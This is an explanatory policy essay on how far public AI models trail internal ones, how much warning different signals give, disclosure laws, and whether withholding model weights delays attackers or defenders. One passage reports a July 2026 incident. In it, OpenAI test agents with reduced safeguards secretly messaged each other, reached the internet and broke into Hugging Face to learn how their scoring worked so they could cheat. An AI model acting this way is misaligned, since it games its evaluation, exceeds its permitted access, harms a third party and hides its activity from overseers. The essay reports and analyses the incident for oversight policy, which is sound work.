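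The o3 interval is a minimum, because OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it. But the announced version may have been weaker than the released one, since developers keep working on a model until it comes out. A delay of a few months is a fair guess for a leading closed model. The table is too small to give a reliable average, and companies may be more willing to mention a delay when they used it for safety work.

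Laboratories may keep future models internal for longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view of what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. A laboratory that keeps its best model can use it to speed up its own work, and competitors cannot train their models on the model's answers. One participant expected companies to sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one that they never release. In that case, even the release date of the best public model would be a poor guide to the internal frontier. Other participants pointed to pressures the other way, including the need for revenue, leaks by staff and a culture of boasting.

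### What the delay does to measured lags

Let M be the published lag, from a closed model's release to that of the open-weight model that matches it. Suppose the closed model existed for a time D before its release, and the open-weight model for a time E before its weights came out. Then

time from the ability first existing to anyone being able to download it = M + D

time between the two developers having the ability = M + D − E

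If M is four months, D is three and E is one and a half, an ability stays under its developers' control for seven months (M + D), and the closed laboratories' lead is five and a half months (M + D − E). Published lags leave out D and E, so they understate the period of control. They also understate the lead whenever D is longer than E.

Kimi K2.5, which scored about a point higher than o3 on the ECI, came out 286 days after o3's release but 403 days after its announcement. OpenAI had published o3's results in December, so outsiders could have used the longer figure, but they would have had only the shorter one if the model had been kept secret until release.

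The delay also leaves other people less time to prepare. Suppose a laboratory builds a model with a dangerous ability in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight developer matches it in August through its own research. The public gets four months' warning instead of seven. If the open-weight developer needed to query the released model to catch up, holding the model back would delay that developer too, and the public would lose less warning time. A laboratory can give the longest warning by announcing the ability early and restricting access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

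A constant delay shifts the public record later without changing its slope. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a three-month delay hides 3.5 points and a six-month delay hides 7. If the delay itself changes, the apparent speed of progress changes as well:

public growth = internal growth × (1 − change in delay per unit of time)

If the internal frontier rises by 14 points in a year while the delay before release grows from two months to six, the public record shows only eight months of progress, or 9.3 points. If the delay instead shrinks from six months to two, the public record gains 18.7 points, and an observer could mistake quicker releases for faster research.

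### The July 2026 incident

Some dangers do not depend on how many people have a model. Thieves can steal its weights, insiders can misuse it, and the model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an introduction to the governance of internal models, suggests that companies may test these models less thoroughly, and run them with fewer safeguards, than the ones they sell. The paper presents this as speculation because outsiders had little information.

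In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents (copies of AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) and reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

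The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers but wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and only secondarily to get answers. The attack did not improve their scores, because the scoring program made no such check.

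OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary of the investigation that the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Neither a deployed average nor a record series based on releases would have included Internal Model 1.

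OpenAI itself was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant the messages were. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The public learned of OpenAI's part the next day, about eight weeks after the team first noticed the agents' behaviour.

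The numbers cover only part of the episode, because METR and its partner, Redwood Research, examined mostly 7 to 13 July. The agents' unauthorised messages began in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own computers continued until 19 July. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them, though they acknowledged that the AI was often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR reported that any removals that mattered to its conclusions were noted.

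### Research led by AI

A model can also change the pace of progress before anyone outside its laboratory uses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised Claude's work.

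A model may overestimate how much another model contributed, so the estimated share is uncertain. The increase is more informative if Anthropic rated both months the same way, because a constant bias could hardly explain a rise from below 1% of the work to a quarter.

If AI led 26% of all the work and nobody would otherwise have done that part, total output was 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what people led themselves, so research went 35% faster rather than 26%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people would have done some of Claude's share.

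In its review, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. Its team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined data on released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Taken at face value, those figures mean that the pace without AI help would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. When the analysis includes other companies' models, the estimate of the overall acceleration falls from 2 to 1.4, and the same calculation gives 1.3. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company judged its research to be significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

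No public average of AI use would reveal a model kept inside a laboratory. OpenRouter's rankings, for instance, leave out a laboratory's own staff, who do not need to buy its models there. Those staff would barely affect even an average that counted every user once. If a laboratory had 5,000 staff and AI had a billion users in total, the staff would have a weight of 0.0005%.

Laboratory staff also use AI far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week just to read everything their agents produced. The share of research that AI leads can therefore rise faster than people's ability to check that research.

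### What outsiders can see

Most public evidence about the internal frontier comes from companies that choose to release it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these releases patchy. Their quality also varies. METR (2026) found that the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and loosely framed questions.

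In November 2026, OpenAI released a chart of its models' *pretraining loss*, a more technical measure, and Anthropic followed on 4 December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss falls as its predictions improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this number and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough.

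Loss is hard to improve artificially by training on a particular benchmark's questions, but it doesn't cover the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. OpenAI traced some of the behaviour behind the July incident to that stage, where cheating and unauthorised messages became more common as training went on, a change that a loss curve would not have shown.

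Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, test some models before release, which may give officials weeks of extra warning. But developers submit models voluntarily, and they have less reason to submit a research model that they never intend to sell.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use directly. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months, but the public cannot see them. The law also requires developers to publish a report on each new model when they make it available to others, so they need not publish one for a model they keep internal.

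New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the act, SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice among the rules that require private periodic reports.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. Neither deadline would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of the security alert that led to the discovery. Most of the delay came before the alert, while OpenAI's staff did not understand what their agents were doing.

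### How much laboratories should disclose

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. The case for such reporting is strongest for AI-led research, because outsiders have almost no other way to detect it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Governments could not act on that advice without figures from the laboratories.

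Security is a good reason to withhold some details. A precise account of the July attack could help someone repeat it, and a list of an unreleased model's abilities could attract thieves. Developers can give such material to a government first and publish it later. The date staff began using a model, or its overall score, would be much less useful to an attacker.

Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts may have reduced risk if they slowed competitors down, but they also left readers unable to check the main finding. METR could at least state that it had relied on redacted evidence, which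 is better than a company publishing only its own conclusion.

News that one laboratory has pulled ahead could also push the others to race. But if the leaks and boasting that researchers described in interviews are common, competitors may already know more than the public does. Secrecy would then hide the race from the public more than it would slow it.

Voluntary access can also affect what investigators write. In its report on the July incident, METR admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings. A legal duty would make investigators depend less on companies' goodwill. Applying it to every large laboratory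 would also answer part of the competitive objection, because none would have to reveal its position alone.

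## How much warning each series gives, and what the gap does to risk

Even a compulsory report on an internal model protects people only if it arrives early enough for someone to act on it. The same is true of a benchmark record or a count of attacks. But early signals are more often false alarms, and waiting for a reliable one may leave too little time to act.

### From a signal to usable warning

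Defenders spend part of the warning time deciding what to do and doing it. What remains is the *usable warning*:

usable warning = (date of possible harm − date of signal) − time to decide and respond

If the result is negative, harm can begin before the defences are ready.

Suppose that on 1 January a company releases a closed model that can carry out a dangerous kind of attack, but its safeguards stop criminals from using it that way. If open-weight models follow after four to seven months, the lag AISI measured for hacking in July 2026, criminals can have the ability between 1 May and 1 August. Suppose also that defenders need three months to decide and respond.

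The table is based on four more assumptions: the company had the model three months before release, outside testers publish their results a month after release, the average model in use trails the record by five months, and officials take two months to detect a rise in attacks.

| Signal | Date | Warning, months | Usable warning, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports its internal model | 1 October | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
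| The closed model comes out | 1 January | 4 to 7 | 1 to 4 |
| Outside testers publish their results | 1 February | 3 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| The average model in use reaches the level | 1 June | −1 to 2 | −4 to −1 |
| An open-weight model reaches the level | 1 May to 1 August | 0 | −3 |
| Officials detect a rise in attacks | 1 July to 1 October | −2 | −5 |

Even someone who watches the best closed models has little time to spare. If open-weight models take only four months, defenders must start by 1 February, so waiting for the outside testers leaves no spare time. Every signal further down the table comes too late for a three-month response.

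The time needed to decide is hard to predict. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They advise against using thresholds to trigger automatic responses, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it. Officials could still save weeks by agreeing beforehand on who will review the evidence and what each agency would do first.

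A late response still helps. Suppose owners install a security fix each month on a fifth of the computers that are still exposed. If they start three months before attackers gain the ability to attack those computers, about half will be protected by the time attackers have it. If they start on the day attackers gain it, none will be protected in time, but about half will be protected within three months.

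### Who has to have the capability

In the example, a single criminal group could cause the harm. The developer alone could cause some harms, while others require millions of users, so the best series to watch depends on the harm.

A leading developer's model can cause damage before it is released, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Reports on internal models give the earliest warning. A record series based on releases gives it months later, or never if the company keeps the model, and a deployed average gives none. The size of the harm depends on what the developer lets the model do, such as how much research it leads and which outside systems it can reach. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up research inside laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. Outsiders would then see little of the progress until a company released something.

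For an attack that any one malicious group could carry out, the record among closed models is the earliest public signal, and the record among open-weight models shows when the group could have the ability. The average user's model hardly matters, because one group in a billion users is enough. The size of the harm also depends on the cost of each attempt, the number of people willing to try and the state of the defences. Incident counts reflect all of these factors for frequent harms such as hacking, but they give no warning of a rare catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because they stay at zero until the first case.

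Other harms, such as job losses or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, grow with the number of users. The deployed average, together with hours of use, is the best guide to their size. The record gives an early hint only of harms that people can foresee from the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions and the effects of flattering chatbots, including "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. Those harms arose from the way people used the models, so no test of ability would have shown them in advance.

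| Who must have the capability | Earliest signal | Late or missing signal | Best guide to the size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer | Reports on internal models | Records based on releases; deployed average | What the developer lets the model do |
| Any one malicious group | Best closed model | Deployed average | Best open-weight model and its cost; incident counts |
| A large share of users | Best closed model, for foreseeable harms | Official economic statistics | Deployed average and hours of use |

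Some government responses take longer than adoption does, so governments may have too little time to prepare even for harms that need many users. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work. If a programme takes three years to build and job losses become serious two years after the first clear signal, a government that starts at the signal will finish a year too late. It can wait for economic data before spending money through the programme, but it has to start building the programme earlier.

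### False alarms

A record needs only one success, so it comes early, but that success may mean little outside the test. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this was very weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than a lawyer's other skills. They add that the tasks that would change a profession most are usually the hardest to test.

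Sometimes the score itself is wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on one widely used test 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

A record that is very expensive to set still gives useful warning and shouldn't be dismissed as impractical. If a model can do something dangerous only with $100,000 of computing per attempt, few criminals can afford it yet, but costs fall quickly, so the expense only delays the harm.

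Suppose defenders must decide whether to act before they know that a danger is real. A three-month response costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 if the danger is real and the response finishes in time. The lag is equally likely to be anything from four to seven months. If p is the chance that the danger is real, acting at once has an expected benefit of 20p − 1, because the response always finishes in time. Waiting two months for a perfect test avoids paying for false alarms, but the response then finishes in time only if the lag is at least five months, which has a two-thirds chance. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore p × (20 × ⅔ − 1), or about 12.3p. Under these assumptions, acting at once is better when p is above about 13%.

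The two are equal when p is about 13%. Above that, acting at once is better, even though most alarms at that probability are false. These numbers are invented, and a response with greater downsides would raise the threshold. Sarma and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate the harm of preparing too much. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply and can hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure how much research they prevent. The strongest candidates for early action are therefore measures that help even if the alarm is false, such as fixing old security weaknesses.

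Averages raise fewer false alarms because one lucky or rigged result barely changes them. They can still mislead when they are based on what users report. In a trial of early-2025 coding tools that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. A survey of those programmers would have shown a speedup when there was a slowdown. The tools have improved greatly since then, but users can still misjudge how much they help.

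### What extrapolation adds

Extending a trend can give warning before a capability arrives. By early December 2026, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index should have been about 169. Suppose, for illustration, that some dangerous ability appeared at 180. At the usual 14 points a year, closed models would reach that score in a little over nine months, and open-weight models would follow four to seven months later. A forecaster who extended the trend would have at least thirteen months' warning before open-weight models had the ability, instead of the four months left if they waited for closed models to reach it.

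The forecast date is uncertain by several months. A three-point error in a score moves it by about two and a half months. If scores grew by 18 points a year, as they did from October 2025 until Claude Fable 5, the date would come two months earlier. A sudden jump like the one in April 2026 could bring it forward further. The largest uncertainty is the threshold, because nobody knows which score on a general index corresponds to a particular kind of attack.

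Forecasts of specific abilities avoid that problem. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their slower scenarios when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. By November 2026, models could finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. On that trend, models would reach two weeks in about March 2027 and four weeks by early summer. Both dates are for tasks with checkable answers, so they may be too early for messier projects.

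Extrapolating the open-weight record is useful mainly for checking dates estimated by adding last year's lag to the closed record. Those dates will be too early if open-weight models have been improving more slowly than closed ones. Extrapolating the deployed average helps employers and schools estimate when most people will have access to a capability, but price cuts and changes to free services can move the average in a day.

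### A small set of series to watch together

In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates AI methods from products, early adoption and later adaptation, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. No single series covers all of these stages. Five would cover most of the harms above:

1. The ability of each laboratory's best internal model, the date staff first used it and the share of research it leads, reported at least to a government.
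2. The best closed model's results on private tests of specific dangerous abilities.
3. The best open-weight model's results on the same tests, with the cost of a run and the hardware it needs.
4. The average ability of the models people use, weighted both by users and by hours.
5. Incidents, sorted by the kind of model involved.

If closed models improve sharply and open-weight models do not, defenders probably have some months to prepare and should start work. If open-weight models catch up but incidents stay flat, attackers may lack the skill or interest, or the test may have exaggerated the danger. If incidents rise before open-weight models catch up, criminals are probably getting access to closed models through stolen accounts or resellers, in which case restricting open weights would not help much.

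Incident data is the weakest of the five series. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports. The database's count rises when journalists become more interested, even if the number of attacks does not.

### The gap as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this limited period, people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

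Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Controls on chip exports can limit how many organisations build the huge computing clusters that train the best models, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. The cost of reaching a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls over time, so a rule against it has to cover more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

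Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying when an ability becomes widely available, and researchers can do so by forecasting the ability earlier. Toner thought a clear forecast was enough to start the buffer, and believed the buffer had already started for AI that helps novices create known pathogens.

How people use the warning time matters more than how long it is. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of diffusion. Toner's examples of adaptation include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine.

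The strongest objection is that the buffer is too short for much of this work. A company can train staff in a few months, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years. If open-weight models follow within seven months, any project that takes longer has to start before the ability appears. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

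These objections favour starting earlier, but they also give some people a reason to force the gap to stay open. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that governments will not tolerate the wide spread of highly capable models. The American administration accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 only after Anthropic demonstrated software that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Such safeguards cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can alter.

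Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restriction keeps the ability scarce for a few months at most. Keeping it scarce for longer would require licences for developers, limits on open-weight models and perhaps controls on where researchers may work. They would rather spend on resilience, for example by paying experts to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They warn that if a country relies on restriction alone, the damage will be greater when restriction eventually fails.

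Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest against permanent restriction. A short delay and investment in defence can go together, and they accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. They also acknowledge that the American government has been poor at the slow, coordinated work that resilience requires. A few months of delay may therefore be easier to get than well-defended hospitals, but the delay achieves little unless someone uses it to improve those defences.

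### Slow adoption and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is that social change will be gradual because what people do with AI lags behind what it can do. Different factors limit how fast people can invent a method, build a product and get others to adopt it. Companies must redesign work around a new tool, much of what employees know is not written down, and regulators slow the tool's use where mistakes could kill people.

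Caution in adopting new tools can be sensible. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor already suspected an infection. Because hospitals adopt such tools one at a time, some can find a fault before all of them depend on the tool.

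Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Because most used it rarely, their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption therefore looked faster when measured by users than by hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals bought few sepsis tools, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for institutional approval. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Hours of use can also understate AI's importance, since an official might base a major policy on a single conversation.

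The group's deeper objection is that a few adopters, namely AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, matter far more than the average. Laboratories know the technology well and face few rules about using it, so they have little reason to wait. If AI speeds up their research enough, the resulting models might help overcome the obstacles that slow everyone else.

The disagreement is partly about different harms. For most jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence, because an employer has to reorganise work before AI can replace many people. Their argument does not extend to crime, as they say in the later essay, because an attacker need not wait for slow organisational adoption. The argument is also weak for laboratories. They wrote in 2025 that risks come mainly from deployment, but in July 2026 a research model that OpenAI never planned to release took part in an attack on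 another company.

### What a wide gap costs

A persistent gap gives power to whoever is ahead. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring a very large reward when AI systems compete directly, as they might in financial trading or a lawsuit. Early leaders can also gain customers and economies of scale that outlast their technical lead. If everyone else relies on a few leading models, a flaw in one affects many products at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows.

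Concentration also makes supervision easier, because regulators have a few leaders to watch rather than thousands of small developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks for a time. But this works only if regulators know what the leaders have built. Because disclosure was patchy in 2026, concentration brought more danger than benefit.

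A wide gap also makes AI harder to judge. Someone who uses a free chatbot may conclude that warnings about AI are exaggerated, while someone who reads only about records may expect mass unemployment within months. Most voters cannot correct these errors, but officials can, by testing the best models and watching how people use ordinary ones, as some government institutes do.

Society also loses chances to learn from small failures. In the gradual scenario that Sarma and colleagues describe, developers deploy each improvement and people see its effects before the next large advance. If laboratories advance several steps before releasing anything, the first visible failure may involve a much stronger model. A limited release to trusted users still allows some of this learning, but those users are less likely to reveal the problems that arise when teenagers or criminals use the model.

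The gap can also close within days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the release dates of five models. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day of the announcement, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it. With these four later models, anyone who waited for the announcement before preparing would have had at most eleven days before the weights were public.

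Few people can run the largest of these models, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. A fall in prices can therefore give more people access, just as a release can. A gap that depends on skills or reorganised workplaces closes slowly, but one that depends on a developer's decision or a price can close before defenders have begun to prepare.

### Whom withholding delays

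Commey's main subject is whether a laboratory should publish the weights of a model that is useful for both attack and defence. The answer depends on who else can get a similar model, and how soon. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access through the developer's service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release with safeguards
- immediate release with almost no restrictions

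Three groups respond. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a rich criminal organisation, can steal an AI model, copy its abilities by training on its answers or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer programmers who lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives. For each policy, the model adds up the benefits over time, subtracts the harm, gives later years less weight and deducts a one-off amount for irreversible losses.

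Suppose a group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. After t years, the chance that it still has none is e^(−λt). If the model would be worth q to that group, immediate release adds on average

q·e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date. Release adds little for people who would have had a substitute anyway. With the paper's illustrative values and a horizon of one year, the results are as follows.

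| Group | Average wait for a substitute, years | Chance of still having none | Value of the model, q | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 | 39% | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 1.43 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Withholding a model therefore delays defenders slightly more than it delays sophisticated attackers. It delays opportunistic attackers most. They have almost no other source, so release would give them nearly the model's full value. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, release helps attackers more than defenders. For example, if defenders wait an average of eight months for a substitute and attackers wait five years, and the model is equally useful to both, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

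After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on commercial models treated the real attack commands as dangerous requests. However, defenders can get this kind of help without a model being released publicly. Commey suggests that developers could give identified emergency teams special access, or that operators of critical infrastructure could keep an approved model on their own machines.

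#### When early access works

Early access for selected defenders provides a head start only if they finish their protective work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ and the release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average, and λ is 0.95. With a one-year window, the chance of success is 70%. On these values, a real head start would give little better than even odds. If a rival's open-weight release ended the window after four months, the low end of AISI's range, the chance would be 50%, and after seven months, the high end, it would be 63%.

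Slow defenders gain almost nothing from a long window. If they take two years on average and attackers take three months, defenders succeed 11% of the time with a one-year window and hardly more often with an unlimited one. In that case, helping defenders work faster would achieve more than delaying another year.

#### Which policy comes out best

In the baseline, early access for defenders scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access is well behind, and nearly unrestricted release is last. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%.

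Those shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. In the main set, its share rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest. Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worthwhile, since they deter some casual attackers.

Supporters of restriction can fairly object that the model takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input. Someone who thinks one irreversible release could kill millions will enter a much larger number, and controlled access will come out ahead. Supporters of release have a strong objection to the model's assumption that one laboratory's restriction keeps opportunistic misuse low indefinitely. In 2026, rivals released comparable weights within months, which gave opportunistic attackers access anyway, so the assumption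 makes withholding by a single company look more effective than it is. Restriction by every capable developer would hold opportunistic attackers back for longer, but it would require the kind of international enforcement that Kapoor and Narayanan consider impractical.

Nobody has measured most of the quantities that would settle the matter, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would become capable only through a public release. AISI's lag measures none of these directly, because a model's release date is not when a particular group learns to use it. Commey proposes that before developers claim that withholding gains time, they estimate the delay for each group and state which protective work they expect defenders to finish, and by when.
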